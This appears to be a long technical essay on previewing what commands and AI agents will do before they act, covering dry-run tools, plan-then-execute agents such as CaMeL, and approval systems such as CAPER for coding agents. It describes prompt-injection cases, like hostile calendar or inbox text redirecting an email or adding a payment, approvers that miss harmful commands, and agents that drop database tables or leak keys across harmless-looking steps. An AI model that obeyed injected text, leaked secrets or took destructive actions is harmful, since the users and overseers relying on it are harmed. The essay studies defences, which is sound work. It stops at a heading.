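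This works for a command like `rm -r`, which does little with the results of its own deletions. It fails when a later step depends on the result of an earlier one. In *How To Know What A Command Or Program Will Exactly Do Before Executing It*, the blogger sk tried it on an email program in the AppImage format, which packs an application into a single file. When an AppImage starts, it creates a temporary directory and attaches its contents there. `maybe` cancelled the creation and reported success. The program then tried to use the directory, found that it didn't exist, and stopped, so the preview contained only one line, about creating a directory.

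sk also tried `sudo pacman -Syu`, which upgrades all the software on an Arch Linux machine. `sudo` couldn't obtain administrator rights under `maybe`, so the upgrade never began, and `maybe` reported that it had detected no file system operations. sk took this as a good result. It is the most dangerous kind of wrong preview, because an upgrade that could replace hundreds of files looks harmless. (`try` would probably not preview this upgrade for an ordinary user either, since the system's files belong to the real administrator.)

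With `maybe`, as with Chef's why-run, later steps run on an unchanged machine, but `maybe` also falsely reports to the program that the change succeeded. The program may then act on both that report and what it reads from the unchanged disk, a combination that could never occur in a real run.

Sun, Liang and colleagues had already argued in *One-way Isolation* for redirecting writes instead of blocking them, since most non-trivial programs will fail if they can't read back what they wrote to a file. Their system, also for Linux, is an early form of what `try` does. Programs inside it can read the host machine's files, but their writes go to private copies. The researchers called this one-way isolation to distinguish it from virtual machines, which usually isolate host and guest from each other. They built it into the kernel's file system layer and measured slowdowns that were typically below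 10%.

### Committing or running again

After the engineer approves, `maybe` runs the command a second time, while `try` keeps the results of the run she has just reviewed.

Suppose a setup script generates a random database password and writes it to a configuration file. The trial run produces the password `k7`. If the engineer commits the changes, the file will contain `k7`, but if she discards them and runs the script again, it will contain a different password from the one she reviewed. A second run can also differ without any randomness. If the developers of libdash publish a new version while she is reading the list, a second `pip3` command may install that version instead of 0.3.1.

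Here u stands for everything outside the files that affects a run, such as the clock, random numbers and replies from servers. The trial produces f(s, u₁), and a commit puts that result on the real disk. A second run produces f(s′, u₂), where s′ is the state of the files by then. The two results agree only if nothing that changed in between affects them. In the README of `maybe`, Weidmann warns that the second run isn't guaranteed to perform the operations in the list. Running on a copy therefore makes a preview possible, and committing the recorded changes makes it exact. In a server-side dry run, the Kubernetes server discards the object it previewed, so there is no recorded result to commit.

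A committed result can be out of date, because the engineer may commit changes days after `try` saved them. A log entry in the upper layer will then have the time of the trial, and a temporary access token may have expired. The preview is exact, but running the script again would give her a more useful file.

The real files can also change while the engineer decides whether to commit. Suppose a script under `try` reads `hosts.conf` at 10:00 and adds a line. At 10:05 a colleague edits the real `hosts.conf`, and at 10:10 the engineer commits. As Lamprou and colleagues describe the commit, `try` replaces the real file with the one in the upper layer, which erases the colleague's edit. The preview is still exact by the definition used so far, because the file ends up with the contents the engineer reviewed, but she reviewed the change as one added line and did not see that committing would also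 remove her colleague's edit.

Sun and colleagues designed their commit to catch this. They treat everything that happened inside the isolated environment as one transaction, and everything that happened outside it in the meantime as another. Changes may go through automatically only if the result is the same as if all the inside work had taken place at the moment of the commit. To check this, they compare two times for each file:

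first read inside the environment > last change outside it.

In the example, the script read `hosts.conf` at 10:00 and the colleague changed it at 10:05, so the check fails. The engineer can then discard her changes, repeat the run, or merge the two versions by hand. If the script had overwritten the file without reading it, the colleague's edit couldn't have affected the script's output, and the check would pass. The check treats appending a line as a read followed by a write. This is too strict for system logs, which many programs append to all the time, so Sun and colleagues look at the contents of those files and merge the additions.

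They chose this rule over serialisability, the usual standard for databases. Serialisability accepts any result that the two transactions could have produced by running one after the other, in either order. If the engineer edits a file inside the environment and a colleague deletes it outside, serialisability would allow the deletion to come last. She could look at the file, approve it, and find it gone after the commit.

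### Database transactions

Many databases have offered this kind of preview for decades. An engineer opens a transaction, runs a command that lowers the price of every product in a category, and queries the table to see the new prices, which nobody else can see yet. If they look right, she commits. Otherwise, she rolls back. Later commands in the transaction use the new prices, and the commit keeps the rows she inspected instead of recalculating them.

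A database also typically locks the rows that an engineer has changed, so a colleague who wants to change one of them has to wait until she finishes, even if she reviews the change over lunch. Sun and colleagues considered this kind of guarantee for files and rejected it. They point out that a system can ensure a consistent automatic commit only by delaying or forbidding work on the host, which would defeat the purpose of an environment meant to leave the host alone.

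Unlike a transaction, `try` lets her accept some of the changed files and reject others. If she accepts a program's new configuration file but rejects the library it refers to, she creates an untested state that no run of the command has produced. `try` warns about some inconsistencies, such as a new file whose directory she has rejected, but it doesn't interpret the contents of configuration files. It also moves files into place one at a time, so a power failure during a commit could leave only some of the changes applied.

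### Requests that leave the machine

By default, `try` allows all network calls, so its README warns that it is not a sandbox and that nobody should use it for commands they don't already trust. If a script run under `try` requests a cloud server, the provider creates it and starts charging for it before the engineer sees the list of changed files.

`letsencrypt.sh` probably crosses this boundary by requesting a certificate from an outside authority and saving it to disk. `try` would list the new files. If the engineer rejects them, `try` discards them, but the authority has still issued the certificate. Her machine is then unchanged while the authority's records are updated, a result she would not have got by either running the script normally or not running it.

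Secrets can leave the same way. In the test with harmful Git hooks, one hook tried to copy the machine's password file into a README. Lamprou and colleagues used an option that hides the file from the command, so the hook had nothing to copy. Without that option, the list would at least have shown the change to the README. If the hook had instead sent the password file to another computer, nothing on disk would have changed and the list would have been empty.

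An engineer can turn off the network with `-x`, but then `pip3` can't download libdash, and the preview shows a failed installation. Sun and colleagues instead allow requests that only read, such as looking up a machine's address. A request that changes something can go to a program in another isolated environment, or to a proxy that holds it until the commit. If the previewed program then queries the change, the proxy must respond as if it had already happened. They built such a proxy for files and envisioned others for the web and email.

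Email is fairly easy to handle, because a program that sends a message rarely needs more than an acknowledgement, which the proxy can supply. A proxy for `letsencrypt.sh` would have to supply a certificate, which only the real certificate authority can sign. The authority might also refuse the request, and the proxy would need a model of the authority's rules to predict that.

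## Plans written before anything is observed

`try` shows the engineer its list only after the script has sent its requests to other machines. To preview those requests, a tool has to find them without running the script, so they must be written in a form the tool can read. How much of a task can be written in such a form depends on how later requests use the replies to earlier ones.

### Programs that a tool can read

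In Haskell, a functional programming language, a programmer can build a sequence of requests as a value, which other code can examine before it runs. Two common ways to build such values are called applicative and monadic. An applicative program fixes the list of requests in advance, while in a monadic program the reply to one request can determine what the next request is, or whether there is one.

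Suppose a program fetches the price of a book from two shops and reports the lower one. In simplified Haskell, the monadic version looks like this:

```
report = do
  a <- get "shop-a.com/price"
  b <- get "shop-b.com/price"
  pure (lower a b)
```

The applicative version does the same job:

```
report = lower <$> get "shop-a.com/price" <*> get "shop-b.com/price"
```

Both versions send the same two requests. The applicative version consists of those requests and a function, `lower`, that combines the replies, so a tool can print both requests. The monadic version consists of a single request and a function that takes the first price and returns the rest of the program. In Haskell, the tool can't look inside that function. It could call the function with an invented price, but it would learn only what follows that price.

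In *Free Applicative Functors*, Capriotti and Kaposi (2014) describe a monadic program, `updateEmails`, that fetches the list of posts on a blog and then sends one update for each post. Nobody can tell how many updates it will send until it has fetched the list. For applicative programs, they can write a short function, `count`, that returns the number of requests without sending any. But the programmer must supply every address and the full content of every request in advance, so she can't write `copy`, a program that reads from one server and posts the result to another.

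Many tasks need a little more freedom than that. If the program should also order the book from the cheaper shop, it has to choose between two orders after it has seen the prices. Mokhov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2019), in *Selective Applicative Functors*, propose a form between the other two, in which the programmer declares every request in advance and the replies determine which of them to skip:

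```
order = ifS (aIsCheaper <$> get "shop-a.com/price" <*> get "shop-b.com/price")
            (post "shop-a.com/order")
            (post "shop-b.com/order")
```

This program requests two prices and places one of two orders, so each run sends three requests. A tool can list all four possible requests without running the program. With *selective*, a library for writing such programs, an analysis can overestimate or underestimate what a run will do (Mokhov, 2024). It can list everything that might happen, which is both price requests and both orders, or only what must happen, which is the two price requests. An engineer with both lists knows that no fifth request is possible, but she needs to see the branch to know that the program will place exactly one order.

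Mokhov and colleagues extend this from yes-or-no choices to any reply with a fixed set of possible values, because the programmer can write down in advance what to do for each value. If the shop replies with the web address where the program should send the order, there are far too many possible values to list, so the program has to be monadic. They find the same division in processor instructions. A conditional jump fits the selective form, but an instruction that reads an address from memory and then uses the data at that address does not.

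A tool must also be able to read the requests themselves. A commenter in the forum thread *An intermediate abstraction between applicatives and monads* points out that the opening example by Mokhov and colleagues uses Haskell's ordinary command for printing text, which a tool can't inspect even when it knows where the command occurs. He suggests representing each action as data with a name and arguments. Otherwise, the reader has to work out the effects of each listed step, as with `make -n`.

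### Conditional plans

In automated planning research, a sensing action is a step that only gathers information, such as checking whether a server is healthy. A conditional plan includes a branch for each possible result of a sensing action. The earlier observation-dependent step, "restart whichever servers fail the health check", is easy to write this way. The plan checks the first server, restarts it if the check fails, then does the same for each remaining server. An engineer can read the whole plan before anyone has checked a server. She could also avoid the branches by restarting every server. This would be a conformant plan, which works whatever the unknown facts turn out to be. She could preview it exactly, but it would restart healthy servers unnecessarily.

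Every observation multiplies the number of possible paths through a conditional plan. A plan with *n* observations that each have *k* possible results has kⁿ paths. Ten yes-or-no observations give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and five observations with 20 possible results each give 20⁵ = 3.2 million.

The plan can be much shorter than a list of every possible outcome. With ten servers, it needs only ten lines, because the branches rejoin after each restart and the next check is the same either way. But if a support agent's next question depends on everything the customer has said so far, the branches never rejoin. Five questions with 20 possible answers each then lead to 3.2 million different endings, and somebody has to write what happens in each.

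Even a short plan can contain a harmful path. Each of the ten lines about restarting a server looks harmless, but if a network fault makes all ten servers fail the check, the plan restarts the company's entire website. Only one of the 1,024 paths does this, and an engineer who approves the plan line by line could easily miss it.

Finding a conditional plan can also be extremely hard. Jussi Rintanen proved in 2004 that when actions have uncertain results and the planner can observe only part of the state, the time needed to decide whether a reliable plan exists can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. This is a worst case, and it applies to finding a plan rather than previewing an existing one. A more ordinary obstacle is that planners for such problems need a complete, hand-specified model of the world, as Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning Commitment of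 LLM under Partial Observability*.

A program in Golog, a 1990s language for programming robots and other agents, can leave some decisions open, such as which of two rooms to visit first. The designer must choose when the interpreter makes those decisions. In offline execution, the interpreter finds a complete sequence of actions before it performs any of them. If the program contains sensing actions, the interpreter has to plan for every possible result. In online execution, it performs one action, reads the sensors, and then chooses the next, so it may discover too late that an earlier action has led to a dead end. In 1999, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Hector Levesque described an online interpreter with a search operator. A programmer puts the operator around any part of the program that the interpreter must plan to the end before starting, such as a dangerous part of the task, and the interpreter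 doesn't need a full plan for the rest.

### Language-model agents that plan first

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a search engine or an email account. In a common design called ReAct, the model chooses each call after reading the result of the previous one. This makes the program monadic, so before the run a user can see only which tools are available.

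Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, tried the opposite. In their system, a Planner writes all the tool calls at once, Workers carry them out, and a Solver uses the results to answer the user. When one call needs the result of another, the Planner writes a placeholder. One of their test questions asks whether this year's Speaker of the House, in 2023, is older than last year's. A plan for it could look like this:

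```
#E1 = SearchDoc[Speaker of the House in 2023]
#E2 = Google[Speaker of the House in 2022]
#E3 = LLM[Who is older, #E1 or #E2?]
```

The placeholders resemble Terraform's unknown values. A reader can see which three tools the system will call, in which order, and where each result will go, but not the full text of the third call. `copy`, which can't be an applicative program, is easy to write in this form because its dependence on an earlier result is a visible name rather than hidden inside a function. (Haskell's arrows are a separate interface for programs with fixed steps and values that flow between them.) But a placeholder is less constrained than an unknown value in Terraform, which belongs to one particular field, because `#E1` can contain any text that a search returns, relevant or not.

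On six public benchmarks, ReWOO used 64% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes) than ReAct, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher on average. It uses fewer tokens mostly because it doesn't send the whole history back to the model after every step. These tests used GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, and every task was a question to answer, so the tools only looked things up or calculated. On one benchmark of trivia questions, the model scored 80.6% with no tools, compared with 66.6% with ReWOO and 59.4% with ReAct. The results show that a model can often guess which lookups it will need, but they are weak evidence about tasks in which the agent changes something.

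In 2025, researchers recommended the same design for a different reason. A step-by-step agent may come across a web page or email with hostile instructions in it and follow them, which is known as prompt injection. In the pattern called plan-then-execute, the agent writes its entire plan before it reads any outside data and, as *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) puts it, the plan is then "held immutable". Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss, John Doe. The plan has two calls:

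```
calendar.read(today)
email.write(____, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The user can see that the assistant will send one email and who will receive it, but the body is blank until the assistant has read the calendar. She can therefore tell that nobody else will get her schedule, though not that it includes a job interview at another company. A hostile calendar entry couldn't add a third call, but it could change the body to anything. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same result in a formal model of agents with fixed plans, where an injection can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer.

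### CaMeL

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2025, replaces the list of calls with a program. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe its design in *CaMeLoT*. One language model sees the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted version of Python. A second model reads emails, web pages and other outside data and extracts what the plan needs, but it has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the plan and stores the extracted values in variables, which the planning model never reads. A plan for telling Bob about a meeting might look like this, in shortened form:

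```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = query_ai_assistant("Extract Bob's email from: {messages}")
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

Here the user can see the text of the message but not who will receive it. If somebody has posted a false address for Bob in the channel, the message will go to that address. CaMeL protects against this mainly during the run. Its interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it, and before each call it applies policies, such as a rule that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source.

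A plan in CaMeL can contain branches and loops. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that data from a tool can affect which existing branch the system takes, but cannot create new branches. CaMeL therefore chooses calls much as a selective program does, while the values in those calls can depend on earlier results, as in ReWOO.

Loops let a short plan cover a great many outcomes. One request that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss is to go through the user's Downloads folder and sort the files into categories. An agent could write this plan:

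```
for file in list_files("Downloads"):
    category = ask_model(file, ["bills", "photos", "work", "other"])
    move(file, category)
```

Forty files can be sorted into four folders in 4⁴⁰ ways, which is more than 10²⁴. The user can still tell from the plan's three lines that the agent will only move files, and only into those folders, though she can't tell where it will put her tax return. The plan is this easy to read because its author limited the reading model to four answers. If the model could invent folder names, the user would know only that her files would end up somewhere. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues limit answers in the same way in another example, where an agent looks for invoices among a user's files. A separate model reads each file and returns only yes or no, so at worst a malicious file is wrongly classified as an invoice.

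#### Checking all the paths

A program can check such plans more thoroughly than a reader can. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built as an extension of CaMeL, translates a plan into a finite set of states, one for each point in the program. An `if` leads to two possible next states. At the end of each round of a loop, the model allows either another round or an exit, so a loop over 40 files needs no more states than a loop over two. A model checker, a program that examines every reachable state, then tests rules such as this one:

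AG(call_isolate_host ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires the plan to request approval from the incident response team before it disconnects a computer from the network. If some path breaks the rule, CaMeLoT returns that path to the planning model, which tries to repair the plan before any tool runs.

Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a safe plan for handling a security alert and seven unsafe versions of it. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The gap isn't surprising, because the researchers designed the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express. CaMeLoT could also reproduce 22 of the 28 policies from CaMeL's own evaluation, which is a better measure of what can be checked in advance. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who has access to a shared file at that moment.

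CaMeLoT may reject a safe plan because its model of a loop includes runs that could never happen. The model covers the names of calls and the origins of their arguments. The rule about incident response guarantees that the plan calls `request_ir_approval`, but the model contains nothing about how disconnecting a computer will affect the people who rely on it. Modeling that would require an effect function for `isolate_host`, like the one a Terraform provider supplies for each type of resource.

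### Instructions found in the data

Suppose a user tells her agent to do everything on the to-do list that Anna emailed her. The planning model in CaMeL doesn't see the email, so it can't write the specific tool calls. It could instead write a loop in which the reading model matches each item to an available tool, with a branch for each tool. That plan would be complete, but its preview would show only that the agent may use any of its tools, any number of times, on anything, like a Terraform plan in which every value is unknown. It would also give up most of the protection, since anyone who can edit the list can choose the tools.

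Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this kind of loss, writing that their patterns deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. They apply plan-then-execute in three of their ten case studies: an assistant that finds and moves files, one that queries databases, and one that handles email and calendars. They don't apply it to their software engineering agent.

The number of everyday tasks lost this way is harder to determine. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL kept "comparable task performance" on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks in chat, banking, travel and office work. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that their extension of CaMeL to several cooperating agents lowered performance, but less so with stronger language models. Nikolaou and colleagues ran 97 AgentDojo tasks without hostile instructions on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and CaMeL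 completed 49. In 22 tasks, including ten of the 20 travel tasks, both CaMeL and CaMeLoT ran a plan that didn't accomplish what the user wanted. In another 17, both blocked the plan because it broke a policy.

Nikolaou and colleagues expect stronger planning models to reduce the 22 failures. That is plausible for failures caused by choosing the wrong tool or misinterpreting the request. A stronger model wouldn't help with Anna's list, because no planner can account for instructions it isn't allowed to read. The results from the 97 tasks don't separate these two causes, and the run didn't include an ordinary step-by-step agent for comparison, so they don't show how many of the 22 failures resulted from planning first.

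### Comparisons with step-by-step agents

Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared the two approaches directly. They gave four language models questions that required several lookups in a database or in Wikipedia. One version of each agent wrote the whole plan first and made a new one only if a tool call failed. The other chose one call at a time. Planning step by step had no consistent advantage in accuracy, and typically used two to three times as many tokens. Individual results went both ways:

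| Questions | Language model | Accuracy, whole plan | Accuracy, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrailQA (database) | Gemini-3-Flash | 84.5% | 69.1% |
| GrailQA (database) | GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% |
| KQA Pro (database) | GPT-5-mini | 90.1% | 91.2% |
| HotpotQA, combined questions (Wikipedia) | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% |

Part of the large gap for Gemini comes from that model's tendency to repeat identical calls when working step by step. On GrailQA, it did so in 29.3% of the questions, compared with 1.9% when it planned ahead.

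Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined tasks and say that exploratory ones may still need step-by-step planning. Two other details call for caution in using the result to support previews. The tools only read data, so a plan that went wrong wasted only tokens. The agent that planned ahead could also replace its plan after a failure, up to eight times, so its actions would often have differed from the original plan a user had approved.

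Huang and colleagues studied planners that lack facts they need. In one of their two test worlds, the agent has to fetch a coin from a named room in a nine-room building without knowing how the rooms connect. An "aggressive" agent assumes the missing connections and plans a route all the way to the coin. A "conservative" agent plans only as far as the connections it has seen. Both solved similar shares of the problems, but the aggressive agents made far more failed attempts, such as trying to walk through a wall. When the aggressive agents also received accurate statistics about the layout (for example, that one room lies to the west of another 83% of the time), they treated the statistics almost as facts and needed about 40% fewer calls to the language model than the conservative ones.

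The longest preview a reviewer sees can therefore be the least reliable. The aggressive agent's plan shows the whole route but includes guesses that aren't marked as such. A conservative plan covers only the next few rooms and usually goes as shown. Huang and colleagues recommend aggressive planning for familiar, low-stakes settings and conservative planning for unfamiliar, high-stakes ones.

The clearest example of a fixed plan's limits comes from robotics. In an experiment in *AEROS* (2026), a robot that followed one plan to the end succeeded in 70 of 100 trials, while a robot that made a new plan after each step succeeded in all 100. The size of the gap depends on the experiment's design, in which one operation, aligning a wrapper, failed 30% of the time and the fixed plan had no branch for that failure. But any plan made in advance can handle only the problems its author anticipated.

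### Replanning with fresh approval

Supporters of planning first can reply that when something unexpected happens, the agent should stop, write a new plan, and ask the user to approve it. Every action would then belong to a plan the user had seen, and the agent could still respond to what it finds.

Capriotti and Kaposi define a function that places an applicative program, whose requests are fixed before it runs, inside a monadic one, whose requests can depend on earlier results. The monadic program can count the applicative part's requests before running it. Similarly, an agent that replans carries out a series of fixed plans joined by decisions that nobody can preview.

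The number of approvals depends on when the agent replans. The adaptive robot in *AEROS* made 5.0 plans per trial on average. If a person had to approve each one, she would mostly be approving the rest of a plan she had already seen, since the original plan would have worked in about 70% of the trials. If the robot replanned only after a failure, and each new plan also had a 30% chance of failing, it would need 1 / 0.7, or about 1.4, plans per trial. Replanning only after failures requires fewer approvals, but it misses surprises that don't cause an error. For example, if a search for Bob's address returns a different Bob, the search still succeeds and the agent carries on with the plan.

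People also review each action less carefully when they have more to approve. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. If the agent needs a new plan after every call, the user must again approve each step separately, without seeing the eventual result.

Once an agent has taken a step that is hard to undo, even a careful user can't get back the choice she had at the start. Suppose she wants to move her booking to a cheaper hotel and approves an agent's plan to cancel the current room and book the other one. The agent cancels, finds that the cheaper hotel has just filled up, and proposes a third hotel that costs more than her original booking. Both previews were accurate, but she would never have approved the cancellation if she had known the outcome. A failed Terraform apply can leave an engineer in the same position, with the old server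 destroyed and no capacity for a new one. Booking the new room before cancelling the old one would help, but asking for approval again doesn't produce that order unless someone notices that one of the steps is hard to undo.

The reply is much stronger when the agent can do all its reading before it changes anything. For the email to John Doe, the agent can read the calendar, draft the message, and then show the user the recipient and the complete text. For Anna's list, it can look up the bills and the free meeting rooms, then propose to pay £84 to the electricity company and book room 3 for Tuesday. The user approves once, with real values in place of the blanks. This is Stevens's division between `gather` and `execute`, with a language model doing the gathering. Somebody else may still take room 3 while Anna reviews the proposal, and gathering information isn't always harmless, as the nightly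 outages at Chef's customer showed.

This arrangement gives up the protection CaMeL was built to provide. The model that writes the second plan has read Anna's email, along with anything other people have put in her inbox, and hostile text there can cause the model to add a payment to the plan. The preview will show the payment with its correct amount and recipient, but the user can reject it only if she notices it. CaMeL's design would have prevented the text from adding the payment.

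Some information becomes available only after the agent acts. A supplier quotes a price only when asked, and an upgrade may reveal a fault only once it is running. A task with *n* points where the agent must act to learn something needs up to *n* + 1 approvals, however much the agent reads beforehand. The user can read the whole message to the supplier before approving it, but she can't yet know what the agent will propose after the supplier replies.

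## Coding agents whose commands are run before approval

A coding agent that works step by step, as in ReAct, chooses each shell command after reading the output of the last. To fix a failing test, it might run the test, read the error message, and then open the file where the error occurred. If o_t is the output of command a_t, and M is the language model, then

a_{t+1} = M(task, a₁, o₁, …, a_t, o_t).

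The next command doesn't exist until the last output does, so a tool can preview only one command at a time.

Many agents ask the user to approve each command before it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of these requests. Users may be approving carelessly, or most of the commands may be harmless. Claude Code can also leave the decision to Auto Mode, which combines a set of rules with a language model that reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the commands' output. Anthropic reports that Auto Mode misses 17% of real cases in which the agent went too far.

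The user and Auto Mode both judge the text of a command, which may not show what the command will do. Wu and colleagues give the example of `make clean && make`, which should delete old build files and compile the program again. The makefile's `clean` recipe deletes `build/` in one project, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which contain the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which recipe will run.

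### One command under CAPER

CAPER, Wu and colleagues' system, runs each shell command before anyone approves it. In one of their test tasks, the agent has to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The agent first reads the makefile, which CAPER allows, and then proposes the command.

CAPER takes a snapshot of the project's Docker container and runs `make migrate` there with network access turned off. `strace`, a Linux tool, records the requests that the command and its child processes make to the operating system. CAPER withholds the output from the agent for now because it might include a password, and restoring the container wouldn't remove the password from the agent's context.

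The recording is too long to review, with a median of 62.5 KB per command in one set of tests. CAPER reduces it to an effects report, whose median size is 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting file changes, attempts to contact other machines, reads of files that hold credentials, and the command's output. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. In this case, it shows that the database file, `app.db`, has shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB.

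A second language model, the approver, reads the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It blocks `make migrate` because the smaller file suggests lost data and there is no backup. CAPER then deletes the altered container, starts a new one from the snapshot, and gives the agent the reason. The agent reads the migration script, copies the database, and runs the script directly instead of through `make`, which completes the migration with every table intact. When Auto Mode allowed `make migrate` in the same task, the command dropped three tables.

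If the approver had allowed the command, CAPER would have kept the altered container and given the agent the output. The command runs only once, so the changes the approver accepts are the ones that stay, as with a commit in `try`.

The report didn't list any tables, so the approver had to infer the loss from the file's size. Luckily, the recipe also ran `VACUUM`, which returns a database's unused space to the disk. Without it, the file might have stayed at 32 KB, and the report would have shown only that something in it had changed. CAPER previews changes to files exactly, but a reviewer may care about what is inside them.

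In another recorded case, the agent runs `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and is supposed to check its dependencies. The script reads `.env`, a file for passwords and keys, and tries to connect to three outside addresses. It changes no files, so a list of changed files would be empty. CAPER's report includes the read and the failed connections, and the approver blocks the command.

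### Judging by text and judging by effects

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks. One comes from SABER (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which an agent receives an ordinary request in a project where something can go wrong. A file may contain hostile instructions, the agent may choose a needlessly risky method, or a note in the project may warn against what the user has asked for. Wu and colleagues used 682 of these tasks and corrected errors in the automatic scoring, so their results aren't comparable with the original SABER results.

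They adapted the other set, YoloFS-Ext, from earlier tests by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does its job but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each task has a safe version with the same request, command and files but harmless tool code, so an approver that blocks the safe version has made a mistake.

The same language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, acted as the agent in all of these runs:

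| System | SABER: harm | SABER: safely completed | YoloFS-Ext: harm | YoloFS-Ext: safely completed | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS (the agent sees its changes and can undo them) | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
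| CAPER | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Auto Mode and YoloFS ran inside Claude Code, while the others used a simpler loop, which could explain part of the difference. When Wu and colleagues replaced Auto Mode's classifier with CAPER inside Claude Code, the share of SABER tasks that ended in harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, the share fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

These systems also differ in their instructions and approving models. For a cleaner test of the effects report, Wu and colleagues gave one approver different information about the YoloFS-Ext tasks:

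| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks with harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects that a model predicted from the code | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects instead of predicted ones | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver saw only the conversation and the command, it prevented much of the harm by treating nearly everything as suspicious. Seeing predicted effects made it safer but no better at recognising harmless tools. For instance, the predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every safe twin that used one. Seeing observed effects almost eliminated these mistakes. The difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks in a single run of each, too few to show that predictions prevent more harm.

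A weaker approver gained less from seeing observed effects. It blocked 4.9% of safe twins, down from 53.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The rise in harm amounts to only eight tasks, but the report may have reassured an approver that couldn't interpret it well.

The language models that Wu and colleagues tested judged better from effects than from text, mainly because they could approve harmless commands with confidence. The tests included no human approvers. YoloFS-Ext also suits reports of effects unusually well, because the harm is always a missing or overwritten file. An approver that saw the command and its effects, but not the user's request, let harm through in only 1.0% of the dangerous tasks and blocked no twins. In real projects, users often want files deleted, so an approver needs to know what they asked for. SABER requires more judgment about what the user wanted, and CAPER's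 worst results there were on tasks that risked destroying data, 14.3% of which ended in harm.

CAPER also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent completed safely, from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. The share in which the agent safely declined or stopped to ask the user rose from 9.1% to 19.1%. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so we can't determine how many of those blocks were mistakes. Every task contains a trap, so the 78.8% figure would probably be lower in ordinary work.

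The extra run adds little time or expense. The snapshot, recording and file comparison add about half a second to an allowed command, and a blocked one takes about 1.5 seconds because CAPER has to restore the container. The approver takes a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report. The language models cost 0.6 cents per SABER task without approval, 1.7 cents with an approver that sees no effects, and 1.9 cents with CAPER.

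### Who decides whether to undo

YoloFS shows the agent nearly the same information about files, but only after the command has run, and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent undid something in 66, and only three of those ended in harm. Of the 36 in which it undid nothing, 33 did. The agent could see the damage, but it often didn't act on it. (YoloFS is meant to have a person review the accumulated changes at the end, which this test left out.)

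*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes an older sandbox that follows fixed rules. It blocks commands on a list of dangerous ones and copies the project before running any other command that might change it. If the command ends with an error, the sandbox restores the copy, which it did correctly in all 20 failures that Yan deliberately caused. But it would keep the result of a harmful command that finishes without an error, as `make migrate` can when its recipe drops three tables. It also doesn't show the user a preview.

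Yan measured its overhead by installing a Python package in a project of about 250 MB, which took 6.51 seconds instead of 4.69. Yan reports this as 14.5%, but those times give 39%. Most of the overhead comes from copying the whole project, whereas CAPER's snapshot stores only what changes and takes about a third of a second.

### Harmless steps that combine

An approver that accepts every command in a run has compared each state with the next, but it has never compared the first state with the last.

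*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes an agent that has to find the cause of an outage. It reads the application's logs, which happen to contain an API key, a password that programs use. It then runs commands to summarise the failures, writes a note about the repair, and prepares a message to the engineers' Slack channel. Each step is normal for this job, but together they can send something derived from the key to everyone in the channel.

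Chen and colleagues explain in general terms why a check on single steps can fail here. Let H be the full history of a run, and v(H) the part available to the check. If an acceptable history H and a harmful history H′ have v(H) = v(H′), the check can't reliably distinguish them. For example, a filter that searches outgoing messages for the key will miss an encoded copy. CAPER's report would have a similar gap, because it connects output only to files the same process read earlier, and here one process reads the log and another prepares the message. The approver might still notice the connection, since it also reads the conversation.

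Hu and colleagues measured how often agents caused harm through several coordinated steps. Among runs in which the agent could act on the task, the share ranged across 13 models from 5.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 37.6% with DeepSeek-R1. None of the runs had an approver, and companies have since released newer models. Some of the steps may have looked harmful on their own, so the figures are an upper limit on the harm that only a check of the whole run could catch.

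### Holding outside effects until the end

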